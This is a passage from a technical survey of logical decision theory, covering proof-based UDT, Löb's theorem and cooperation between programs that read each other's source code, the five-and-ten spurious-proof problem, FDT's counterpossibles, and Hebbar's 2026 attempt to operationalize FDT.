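The agent stops there and never considers the payoff of 1. (The "no" in the second row takes some defending, since the agent does not in fact defect and the statement is therefore true. The defence comes with the five-and-ten problem below.)

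The same search can also work when Column runs a separately written program S′ with different names for the actions. The agent needs the theorem that S′ gives the corresponding output on the corresponding input. If PA proves that theorem, any proof about payoffs can use it as a step. Soares and Fallenstein see this approach as advantageous because nobody has to locate the agent in its environment first; a proof of what follows from A = *a* does so implicitly.

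The algorithm is impractical because the agent needs a halting oracle to establish that PA does *not* prove a statement. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein defend this by saying that they want to define the best choice, and that a definition need not run on a real computer.

### Löb's theorem

Proof-based agents reason about what they themselves can prove, and the main result about such reasoning is due to the logician Martin Löb, who published it in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. PA can also prove this about itself:

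□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves the statement "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA also proves P. Anyone who trusts PA believes that statement for every P, but PA can prove it only for those P that it also proves. When P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem yields Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

### Programs that read each other's code

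LaVictoire and colleagues used the theorem to get cooperation between programs that are not copies. The programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Several earlier writers had proposed a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. LaVictoire and colleagues call it CliqueBot. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a CliqueBot that differs by a single character. J. V. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and R. Preston McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other.

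FairBot replaces the comparison of texts with a proof. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, however, each waits for a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let C₁ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and C₂ the reverse. The argument that they cooperate has three steps:

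1. By reading the two programs, PA can prove □C₁ → C₂ and □C₂ → C₁.
2. A proof of both statements together would contain a proof of each, so PA can prove □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "C₁ and C₂". Each FairBot learns that the proof exists, and both cooperate.

Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft. The argument does not require the two programs to have similar source code. They can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove every theorem of some shared system for which Löb's theorem holds.

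FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so passes up the payoff of 3 it would get by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues regard this as a fault. They point out that almost anything can count as a CooperateBot if the situation is described broadly enough. A cold virus, for example, "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which defects against everyone. The stronger system is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.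 PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

Real programs have no oracle, but LaVictoire and colleagues remark that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with others of its kind if the limit is high enough. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed and derives mutual cooperation from it.

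These programs achieve the mutual cooperation that the superrationality argument was meant to establish, and they meet Binmore's objection to it. But FairBot doesn't compare the consequences of its options. Its programmer decided in advance that it should cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the result depends on that decision. Suppose two programs instead defect if PA proves that the opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. By Löb's theorem, the same three steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that they defect against each other.

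### The five-and-ten problem

The same mechanism can lead an agent to an absurd choice. For example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The world program returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of any statement of the form "A = 5 → U = *x*, and A = 10 → U = *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This rule looks safe because taking the $5 never pays more.

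Let P be the statement "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0". The trouble arises as follows:

1. Assume that PA proves P. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. If the agent takes the 5, the world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. If the agent takes the 5, then A = 10 is false. A false statement implies anything, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true as well.
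4. P is therefore true if PA proves it. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out, and PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The proof that taking the 10 yields nothing is a *spurious proof*. It contains no error, and its conclusion is true in ordinary logic's sense of "if", but only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent doesn't take the 10 because of the proof. More thought won't help the agent, since it has made no mistake to find.

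Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, and describes an even more careful agent. It receives a proof from outside and acts on it only after checking that the proof is valid and shows one action to be at least as good as every alternative. A malicious supplier can still give it a valid proof that 5 is best. The supplier's program searches for a proof of exactly that claim. If it finds one, the agent acts on it and the claim comes true, so Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't safely use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because such arguments can lead it to take arbitrary actions. A designer who wanted to fill in Dai's M would therefore need to ensure more than that its outputs are true.

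### Two ways to block spurious proofs

One repair, due to Nesov, is known as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds it into the following algorithm:

1. If PA proves A ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, find for every action *a* a utility *u* such that PA proves A = *a* → U = *u*. If some action has no such theorem, give up.
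3. Return the action with the highest utility.

If PA proves only truths, step 1 ensures that it can't prove that the agent won't take a particular action. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the 10, for example, the agent would take it, and the theorem would be false. This also rules out the spurious proof. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world program. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, the two together would imply A ≠ 10, and the agent would then take the 10. PA therefore proves only the natural theorems. Slepnev uses the same reasoning to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and notes that it carries over to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma.

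Slepnev's new agent does not need the earlier limit on the length of proofs, which he had come to see as an arbitrary constant that the world program did not determine. The agent always takes the action that PA proves optimal, if there is one.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) is less satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart, taking any action that has probability 0, may only raise that probability to an infinitely small value.

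Another repair is to control the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent with a halting oracle that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action, records the first one that PA proves, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. He shows that, for each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proves a false payoff for some action, it can also prove that the agent won't take that action. Every payoff for the action is then provable, so the agent records the first one on the list.

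Whether this leads to a bad choice depends on which payoffs come first. If the list for taking the 10 begins with 0 and the list for taking the 5 begins with 5, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the 5. If both lists begin with 0, the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. If both lists begin with 10, the highest payoff available, the agent takes the 10. He proves that when one knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs, the only orders that guarantee the best choice are those that start every list with the highest possible payoff or with an imaginary payoff above all the real ones. Such an order has the same effect as playing chicken. A proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible, so the agent would take it or another that looked equally good.

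The best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein has this property, which is why the entry in the second row of the table above is "no". Slepnev's 2010 algorithm also had a form of it, because it picked the largest utility in any theorem it found. But the protection covers only an agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine asking the algorithm what would be best for a different program that always returns "low" but could in principle return "medium" or "high". The outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 respectively. PA proves that this program never returns "medium", so it also proves that "medium" would yield 3. If the algorithm considers "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". The program returns "low" regardless of the proof, so nothing makes the false conclusion unprovable.

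### Why the shortest proof is no guide

Preferring short proofs is a more natural idea, but Slepnev's 2012 post shows that it gives little protection. It works in the original five-and-ten problem, where the theorems that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 10 have very short proofs, and an agent that found them first would choose correctly. But if the world program does a long, pointless computation before it pays out the 10, the proof that 10 yields 10 must follow that computation to its end, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length. An agent that begins with the actions whose proofs are likely to be short may then take the 5.

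In the discussion of the 2011 algorithm, a reader proposed a subtler test, which would reject "if P then Q" whenever the easiest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true anyway. Slepnev replied that one could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to lengthen only some proofs. Another suggestion was to give each instance of the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev objected that the instances would have to share their random events, which is unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, when one twin defects at random, the other still cooperates, and defecting appears to yield a payoff of 3.

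*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case in which the misleading proof doesn't depend on showing that the agent will avoid the action. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, action 1 looks like the better choice.

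However, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 1 only if PA has proved that it yields 10. In that case PA can also verify that the agent takes action 1, so it can prove that the payoff is 10 and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent PA could prove this, and if PA is inconsistent the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. The post argues for trusting the intuition that action 1 wouldn't really yield 0. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* says of Troll Bridge, a related puzzle, that tying an agent's beliefs more closely to logic can make its decision much worse.

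### A stronger theory, and how far it helps

In the last example the agent would do better with more axioms. If it searched for proofs in PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, it could prove from the world program that action 1 yields 10, and it would take that action. Fallenstein turned this observation into a general result about modal UDT, which is proof-based UDT written in provability logic, a language of simple statements, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the symbol □. One advantage of this translation is that an ordinary computer can work out what such agents do, although the agents themselves consult an oracle. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this for pairs of players.

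For every decision problem that is provably *extensional*, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome that any agent could get. A problem is provably extensional if one can prove within provability logic that any two agents with the same output get the same outcome, even if their code differs. The axiom can state which outcome each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, and it can't prove that any action leads to something better, because its axioms are all true.

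In this form, the result is not very informative, since a designer who could supply the axiom would already know the answer. Fallenstein proved a more informative version in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. For any rival decision theory expressible in provability logic, if modal UDT's axioms are enough to prove what the rival would do in an extensional problem and which outcome it would get, modal UDT does at least as well. It searches from the best outcome down, so it either stops at a better outcome or reaches the rival's action and takes it. A commenter added that the axiom needn't be specific to the problem. It is enough to assume that PA is consistent, that PA with this assumption is consistent, and so on for enough steps. The result also holds for the version of modal UDT that plays chicken.

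The number of steps depends on the problem, and no fixed set of axioms is enough for all of them. For any modal decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem in which the world program computes what T would do in that same problem. It then gives an agent the second prize for doing the same as T and the first prize for doing anything else. The problem is extensional, because only the agent's output matters. T gets the second prize, while a program that always returns some other action gets the first. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can beat this problem, but another evil problem defeats that version too. A fair reply is that such a problem amounts to a calculation slightly too hard for the theory it targets, and that a rival program that wins has either done more reasoning or had the answer built in.

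A different pair of problems is harder to dismiss. In the first, the agent receives a prize if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action *a*. In the second, the proof must instead show that the agent takes the alternative, *b*. Always taking *a* wins the first problem and always taking *b* wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both, because that would require acting differently in the two worlds. A modal agent can distinguish the worlds only by what is provable about them. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the agent would act the same in both. This argument can be carried out within PA. If PA could also prove that the agent takes *a* in one world and *b* in the other, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

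These problems are not extensional, because the prize depends on what PA can prove about the agent, and two agents with the same output may therefore fare differently. Fallenstein's optimality result covers a predictor that runs the agent's program but not one that reasons about it, so it doesn't apply to these problems or to any game against an opponent like FairBot, which responds to proofs.

### What theorems capture and what they miss

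Proof is well suited to recognising exact equivalence. Another program can be written separately from the agent's own, as long as PA can prove that the two correspond. The proof usually has to match the structure of the two programs, because the agent can't compare their outputs without running its own program to the end, which would mean finishing the decision it is trying to make.

Equivalence is also nearly the only relation that the method handles well. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 post judged the prisoner's dilemma trivial for identical programs with identical payoffs and moderately difficult for different programs. The known solutions for different programs worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as FairBot does. For players with different payoffs, there was "no foothold at all". Dai's game with payoffs of 5 and 4 is an example of this last case.

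Partial dependence is a further difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This is above the twin dilemma's threshold of three quarters, so cooperating is better. If the 80% appears in the world program as an explicit random event, the program can return the average payoff of the agent's action, and PA can prove statements about it. But an agent may instead be unsure whether S′ is equivalent to S. If PA proves neither the equivalence nor what S′ does, the agent may have no theorem about the payoff of either action. It then reaches the end of its list and returns the alphabetically first action, "cooperate", even if it thinks equivalence is very unlikely.

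Often a proof exists, but finding it takes too much computation. An agent that only searches for proofs up to a certain length will miss any consequence whose shortest proof is longer. More computing power doesn't always help, because in the problem called "agent simulates predictor" an agent does worse when it can prove what its predictor has already concluded.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed that an agent that replaces proofs with probabilities and maximises expected utility, as in Dai's formula, can still choose badly when its probabilities are accurate. In the example, action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent's source of probabilities assigns 99% to "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first because the agent never took action 1. A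 test that penalised the source for assigning high probabilities to false statements would not detect the problem.

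## Tracing consequences through logical causation

An agent that reasons with the "if … then" of ordinary logic can go wrong because any statement about what an untaken action would lead to counts as true. CDT instead takes a causal model, changes the variable for the agent's action and works out the effects. Several logical decision theories use the same method but change the output of the agent's algorithm.

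### Interventions on a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard version of the method. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To *intervene* on a node X, written do(X = x), one cuts the arrows that lead into X, sets X to x and recalculates the nodes downstream, which are those that can be reached by following arrows from X. The other nodes keep their old probabilities. For example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings rain. A falling needle is therefore evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make rain more likely, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the pressure to the needle.

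In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has arrows to her act and to the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the predisposition, so the probability that the box is full stays the same and a follower of CDT takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the predisposition with a node for the output of the agent's decision function. Intervening on that node changes both the act and the prediction.

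The arrows in a logical decision theory's graph represent subjunctive dependence, which is broader than causation but narrower than correlation. It includes ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down the result of a calculator in Paris and would have written something else if the result had been different. It excludes coincidence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The relation also doesn't require a shared history, since two species on different sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree.

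### The formula of functional decision theory

With such a graph, Yudkowsky and Soares can state FDT in one line:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(⌜FDT(P, G, x)⌝ = a))

The terms are these:

- x is everything the agent has observed.
- P is a probability distribution over physical events and the results of computations.
- G is a graph of how a change in any of these variables would affect the others.
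- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- ⌜FDT(P, G, x)⌝ is the node in the agent's model that stands for what FDT returns on these inputs. The corner marks distinguish this node from the action on the left, which is the result of the whole calculation.
- argmax_a selects the action a with the highest expected utility.

The model therefore contains a node whose name refers to the model itself. This is harmless, because the agent can have a name for its output without knowing the output, and Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, but they compare single actions because both versions give the same results in their examples.

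The corresponding formula for CDT maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). It intervenes on the physical act and conditions on the observation x. FDT uses x only to select the node on which to intervene. The difference matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees a full box intervenes on her output for the input "full". Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Her options are then worth:

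- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000, or $990,000 + $10*q*
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000, or $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing is better by at least $979,010. The agent calculates this while looking at the million, yet when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the box would probably have been empty.

Lewis argued for taking both boxes because they contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor has done. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison already assumes CDT's method of constructing hypothetical cases. If we instead hold fixed the link between the agent's output and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes her poorer. Each method has its own notion of one option dominating another, so dominance cannot settle which method is right.

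The answer therefore depends on G, which the formula takes as given. Yudkowsky and Soares considered replacing the graph with an operator, true(φ), that would revise P to represent a scenario in which the logical sentence φ holds, but nobody knows how to define the operator. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. No one has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Whoever draws the graph must therefore do the work that Dai assigned to the mathematical intuition M.

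### Supposing the impossible

If a function returns A on some input, it does so in every possible world. A conditional that begins "if this function returned B on that input" is therefore a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. An agent following FDT has to evaluate one for each action it doesn't take.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but consider it a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to evaluate only a narrow class of counterpossibles, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's output changed, and people handle these fairly well.

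The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. They don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say a capable follower of FDT would be almost certain in advance that she one-boxes. Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, is a better comparison for her. Yudkowsky and Soares say elliptic curves should have different properties if the theorem were false, but they give no method for working out what those properties would be.

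CDT also considers impossible cases. Hebbar, in *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), describes a deterministic agent simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each run can press a button or do nothing. If at least two runs press it, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one does, it loses $1. A CDT agent that expects the other runs to do nothing won't press, because it expects to lose $1 by pressing. But three identical deterministic runs can't produce exactly one press. Hebbar concedes that FDT considers impossible cases too, but finds its treatment of them more reasonable than giving up $1,000 to avoid a penalty that could never occur.

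One way to try to avoid counterpossibles is to ask "What if I used a different function?", since an agent could have had a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. The agent's actual decision function *d* estimates how well the agent would do with each of a set of other functions, then copies the output of the best. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor examines *d*. If the agent imagines replacing *d* only in its own head, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing looks better. To get the million, it must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes the predictions that would be right for the replacement. The agent still has to know what would change if *d* behaved differently, so Yudkowsky and Soares reject FDT′ as saving no work.

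*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* nevertheless defends a similar substitution. To imagine that a function *f* returns B, one takes every process that depends subjunctively on *f* and replaces *f* there with a similar function *f*′ that does return B. The imagined world is then consistent, which answers the complaint about impossibility. But one still needs a list of the dependent processes, and the post doesn't specify how similar *f*′ must be to *f*.

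### Drescher's problem

An agent may know how the relevant facts are logically related without knowing which of them should change with its decision. Gary Drescher showed this in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). In timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, the agent also intervenes on a node for its decision computation. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the choice determines the result of that computation and of all "other computations dependent on that logical computation". Drescher asked what "dependent" means here.

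His example is a variant of the transparent Newcomb problem. Let C be the agent's decision on seeing a full box, and let D be the predictor's simulation of that decision, with D true if the simulated agent takes one box. Let E be an unrelated mathematical statement, for instance that a certain distant digit of π is 0. The predictor fills the box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true, written D xor E. The agent sees the million dollars in the box and so learns that D xor E is true. It has not calculated the digit, but it values E being true at a billion dollars.

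When the agent imagines changing C, D changes too, because they are the same computation. Then either E or D xor E must also change. If the agent holds D xor E fixed, because it can see the money, then taking one box implies that the digit is not 0 and taking both implies that it is, so the agent takes both in the hope of a billion dollars. If it holds E fixed, the contents of the box change instead. This second reading is the sensible one, since a choice about boxes can't affect π. Yet the inference from D to E is valid, so if "dependent" only means that the agent can infer one result from the other, timeless decision theory gets the wrong answer.

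Dai replied that UDT1 avoids the mistake. He wrote the problem as a world program in which the digit has a 10% chance of being 0. The agent takes both boxes if it sees an empty one, so only its output on "full" remains to be chosen:

| Output on "full" | Digit is 0 (10%) | Digit is not 0 (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Empty: $1,000,001,000 | Full: $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Both boxes | Full: $1,001,001,000 | Empty: $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

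The billion adds the same amount to both averages, and one-boxing is better by $799,100. UDT1 gets this right because it ignores its input when working out what depends on its output. It therefore never treats D xor E as known, and without that knowledge E is independent of its choice.

Drescher thought the solution came from how Dai had written the program, which used the agent's code S for both the decision and the prediction. The predictor could instead call a fixed function S1 that in fact gives the same output as S. The two programs give the same payoff for the output that S actually returns, but they differ in what would have happened if S had returned something else, and the second program favours taking both boxes. Drescher worried that UDT1 "may covertly beg the question", because whoever writes the world program has already decided what depends on the agent. Dai answered that a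 real agent would consider all possible world programs and use its memories and observations to work out which ones call it. The agent can learn where its own code runs this way, but not when a separately written function should count as the same.

One solution Yudkowsky considered was to draw a complete graph of which mathematical facts make others true, but he preferred to treat facts learned by mathematical reasoning differently from facts learned by observation. The agent learned D xor E by looking at a box, so the graph should show the box as a physical effect of D and E. Changing D then changes the box but not E.

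Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. An agent that reads the output of an automatic theorem prover has learned mathematics by observing a machine. Conversely, the predictor could give the agent, in advance, a mathematical proof from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box is full. The agent could then know D xor E without looking.

Yudkowsky then suggested that D controls another fact only if the agent can discover the correlation between them without anyone having already computed D. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that the agent and a stranger will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The stranger might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor might have found the match by computing both choices, in which case cooperating would not change the paper. But an agent that reads two programs and proves that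 their outputs match, before it knows either output, has found a real dependence. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc. Drescher objected that it was circular, because the agent needs to know what depends on D before it can draw the arrows meant to define dependence.

### Separating the rule from the notion of cause

Dai's solution ignores the observation, while Yudkowsky's changes what counts as an effect. These correspond to the two changes by which MacDermott and colleagues turn CDT into FDT, and their mechanised causal graphs represent each change separately. In such a graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable above it, its *mechanism*, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. With U for utility and Obs for what the agent has observed, the theories maximise:

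- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

FDT's formula replaces D with D̃ and omits Obs. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed to acting. If it intervened on its rule but kept conditioning on seeing a full box, it would still treat the million as certain.

The formula doesn't say what it means to intervene on a rule. In the twin dilemma, both agents compile their rules from the same source code. If an intervention changes the result on one machine only, the twin's rule stays as it was. On the logical notion of causation the twin's rule changes too, so the graph needs an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with such an arrow *logical-causal*. Combining the choice of formula with the choice of graph gives six theories:

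| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Unlike an updateless theory, an updateful one conditions on the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues had not seen updateful FDT in earlier work. Evidential reasoning, like reasoning with a logical notion of cause, leads an agent to cooperate with its twin, whether or not the agent updates.

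Decision rules also help to state problems coherently. Suppose a predictor puts a million in a transparent box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing will always prove her wrong, and a graph of the situation would contain a loop, because the decision and the prediction affect each other. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by making predictions depend on the rule. The rule determines what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the agent never sees one, so the predictor can base her prediction on that.

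### Parfit's hitchhiker as a test of the operator

Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (13 March 2026) tries to specify both the intervention and the graph. It begins with Parfit's hitchhiker. An arrow runs from the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to the driver's decision, and another runs from that decision to "I am in town". Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

In an ordinary causal graph, the effects of an act lie in the agent's future, so it can't have observed them when it chooses. In a logical graph it can. The hitchhiker standing in town has already observed something downstream of her decision, and a definition of the intervention must specify what happens to this knowledge. Hebbar combines two choices: whether to cut the arrows into the decision node, and whether to forget the observed values of nodes downstream. The results are these:

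| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | Pays |

If the agent remembers that she is in town, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000. If she forgets, paying is still worth 999, but refusing is worth 0 because the driver leaves her in the desert. An agent who remembers might still pay because she had committed to it, or because she honours the commitments she would have wanted to make. Hebbar wants to know which operators lead her to pay without either kind of commitment.

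The hitchhiker problem doesn't show whether to cut the arrows into the decision. If they are kept, the decision remains evidence about whatever is upstream of it. An agent that keeps them pays in a logical version of XOR blackmail, because paying is evidence that a disaster hasn't happened, even though it does nothing to prevent one. Such an agent also seems more likely to cooperate with distant strangers whose choices only correlate with its own. Hebbar is unsure whether it is better to cut the arrows or keep them.

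An agent must be selective about what it forgets. The hitchhiker must forget that she is in town but remember that her being there depends on whether she pays. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also has the agent erase what it has seen, and gives an example of erasing too much. An agent in the transparent Newcomb problem knows that it will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000 if it takes one box, and between nothing and $10 million if it takes both. If it forgets everything about how it decides, neither option has a definite value, because the value depends on the later choice. The post solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions.

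### What makes one logical fact the cause of another

Hebbar thinks that some logical facts cause others. For example, "my algorithm one-boxes" causes "the predictor fills the box", and not the reverse. Hebbar proposes inferring the direction of causation from patterns of conditional independence, as researchers do with ordinary causes. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two gives no further information about the other.

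Drescher's problem illustrates how this could work. Before the agent looks at the box, D and E are independent, because the agent learns nothing about the decision from the digit. Once the agent knows whether the box is full, either one determines the other. When both D and E are also related to the box, this pattern fits the graph Yudkowsky wanted, with arrows from D and E into the box. However, the agent must use the probabilities it had before looking. The test also fails if the agent gives D a probability of exactly one half, because the box is then independent of E as well, and a graph with arrows from E and the box into D fits the same probabilities.

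More generally, several graphs can match the same probabilities but predict different effects of interventions. Hebbar considers this the biggest obstacle to the approach, but expects it to matter less in practice because real graphs have so many variables. Hebbar's *A simple rule for causation*, published on 24 February 2026, recommends testing "A causes B" by searching for something related to A but not to B. A knock on a barometer is related to the needle but not to the weather, so the needle doesn't cause the rain. If a thorough search finds nothing like this, that is usually strong evidence that A causes B. In Newcomb's problem, an error by the predictor would be related to the contents of the box but not to the agent's algorithm, so the contents don't cause the algorithm's output.

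The test needs probabilities for logical facts, and it fails once the agent knows them, because facts with probability 1 no longer vary together. *Operationalizing FDT* considers three sources for the required relationships:

- The agent's ordinary model of the world, if that model assigns joint probabilities to logical facts. The agent would have to return to an earlier state of the model or erase some of the arguments it has learned. Hebbar has no specific method for this.
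- A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. The agent could consult the probabilities from a step at which the fact was still unknown.
- The information that arguments for two facts have in common. If the shortest proof of "A and B" is shorter than the shortest proofs of A and of B put together, the proofs share some structure, and A and B count as related.

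The agent can measure the information two facts share even when it already knows both, so it doesn't have to simulate ignorance. Since people often become confident of a statement without a proof, Hebbar would extend the measure to *heuristic arguments*, which give good but inconclusive reasons. The resulting graphs still need to be checked to see whether they would match intuitions about logical causes. A commenter asked how the measure could represent facts that make each other less likely, because a proof of A can never make B harder to prove. The measure may also share a weakness that Slepnev found in tests based on ease of proof, where changing the formal system can lengthen some proofs and not others.

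### The steps left to intuition

Hebbar's full procedure is as follows:

1. Write down an intuitive guess at the causal structure connecting the relevant logical facts.
2. Check whether the facts satisfy the independence conditions that the graph implies, and revise the graph until they do. If some probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, go back to an earlier state of the model or use shared information instead.
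3. For each option, forget all observations downstream of the decision node, cut the arrows into it, and condition on its having that value.
4. Never update on observations.

Hebbar says that a proper formalisation would eliminate the first step, in which a person chooses which logical facts to include and makes a first guess about how they connect. If an agent did not include the output of a separately written program S′, its graph would have no arrow to that output, even if the rest of the graph passed the tests. Hebbar also takes no position on the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as an easy case for FDT, although they too call the problem badly confused.

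Forgetting downstream facts doesn't replace every kind of updatelessness. In a logical version of counterfactual mugging, a mathematical fact that the agent already knows replaces the coin toss. The fact isn't downstream of the agent's decision, so the agent remembers it and refuses to pay. Hebbar would have to add a separate rule for judging policies by earlier logical beliefs.

The ban on updating prevents double counting. Suppose experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. If she reasons that she is twice as likely to find herself awake after tails, she assigns tails odds of 2 to 1. If she is an FDT agent, she also knows that her algorithm places every bet twice after tails, which doubles the stakes. Counting both leads her to bet at odds of 4 to 1, when the bets break even at 2 to 1. Hebbar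 sees no elegant solution and has the agent keep the beliefs about the physical world that it had before any observation. Logical arguments can still change the agent's beliefs, to a degree Hebbar doesn't specify.

This restores the distinction that Drescher attacked. An agent is allowed to learn from a sum it works out in its head, but not from the same result read off a calculator, because reading it counts as an observation. Hebbar calls the boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether a better one exists.

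## Conditioning on one's own policy

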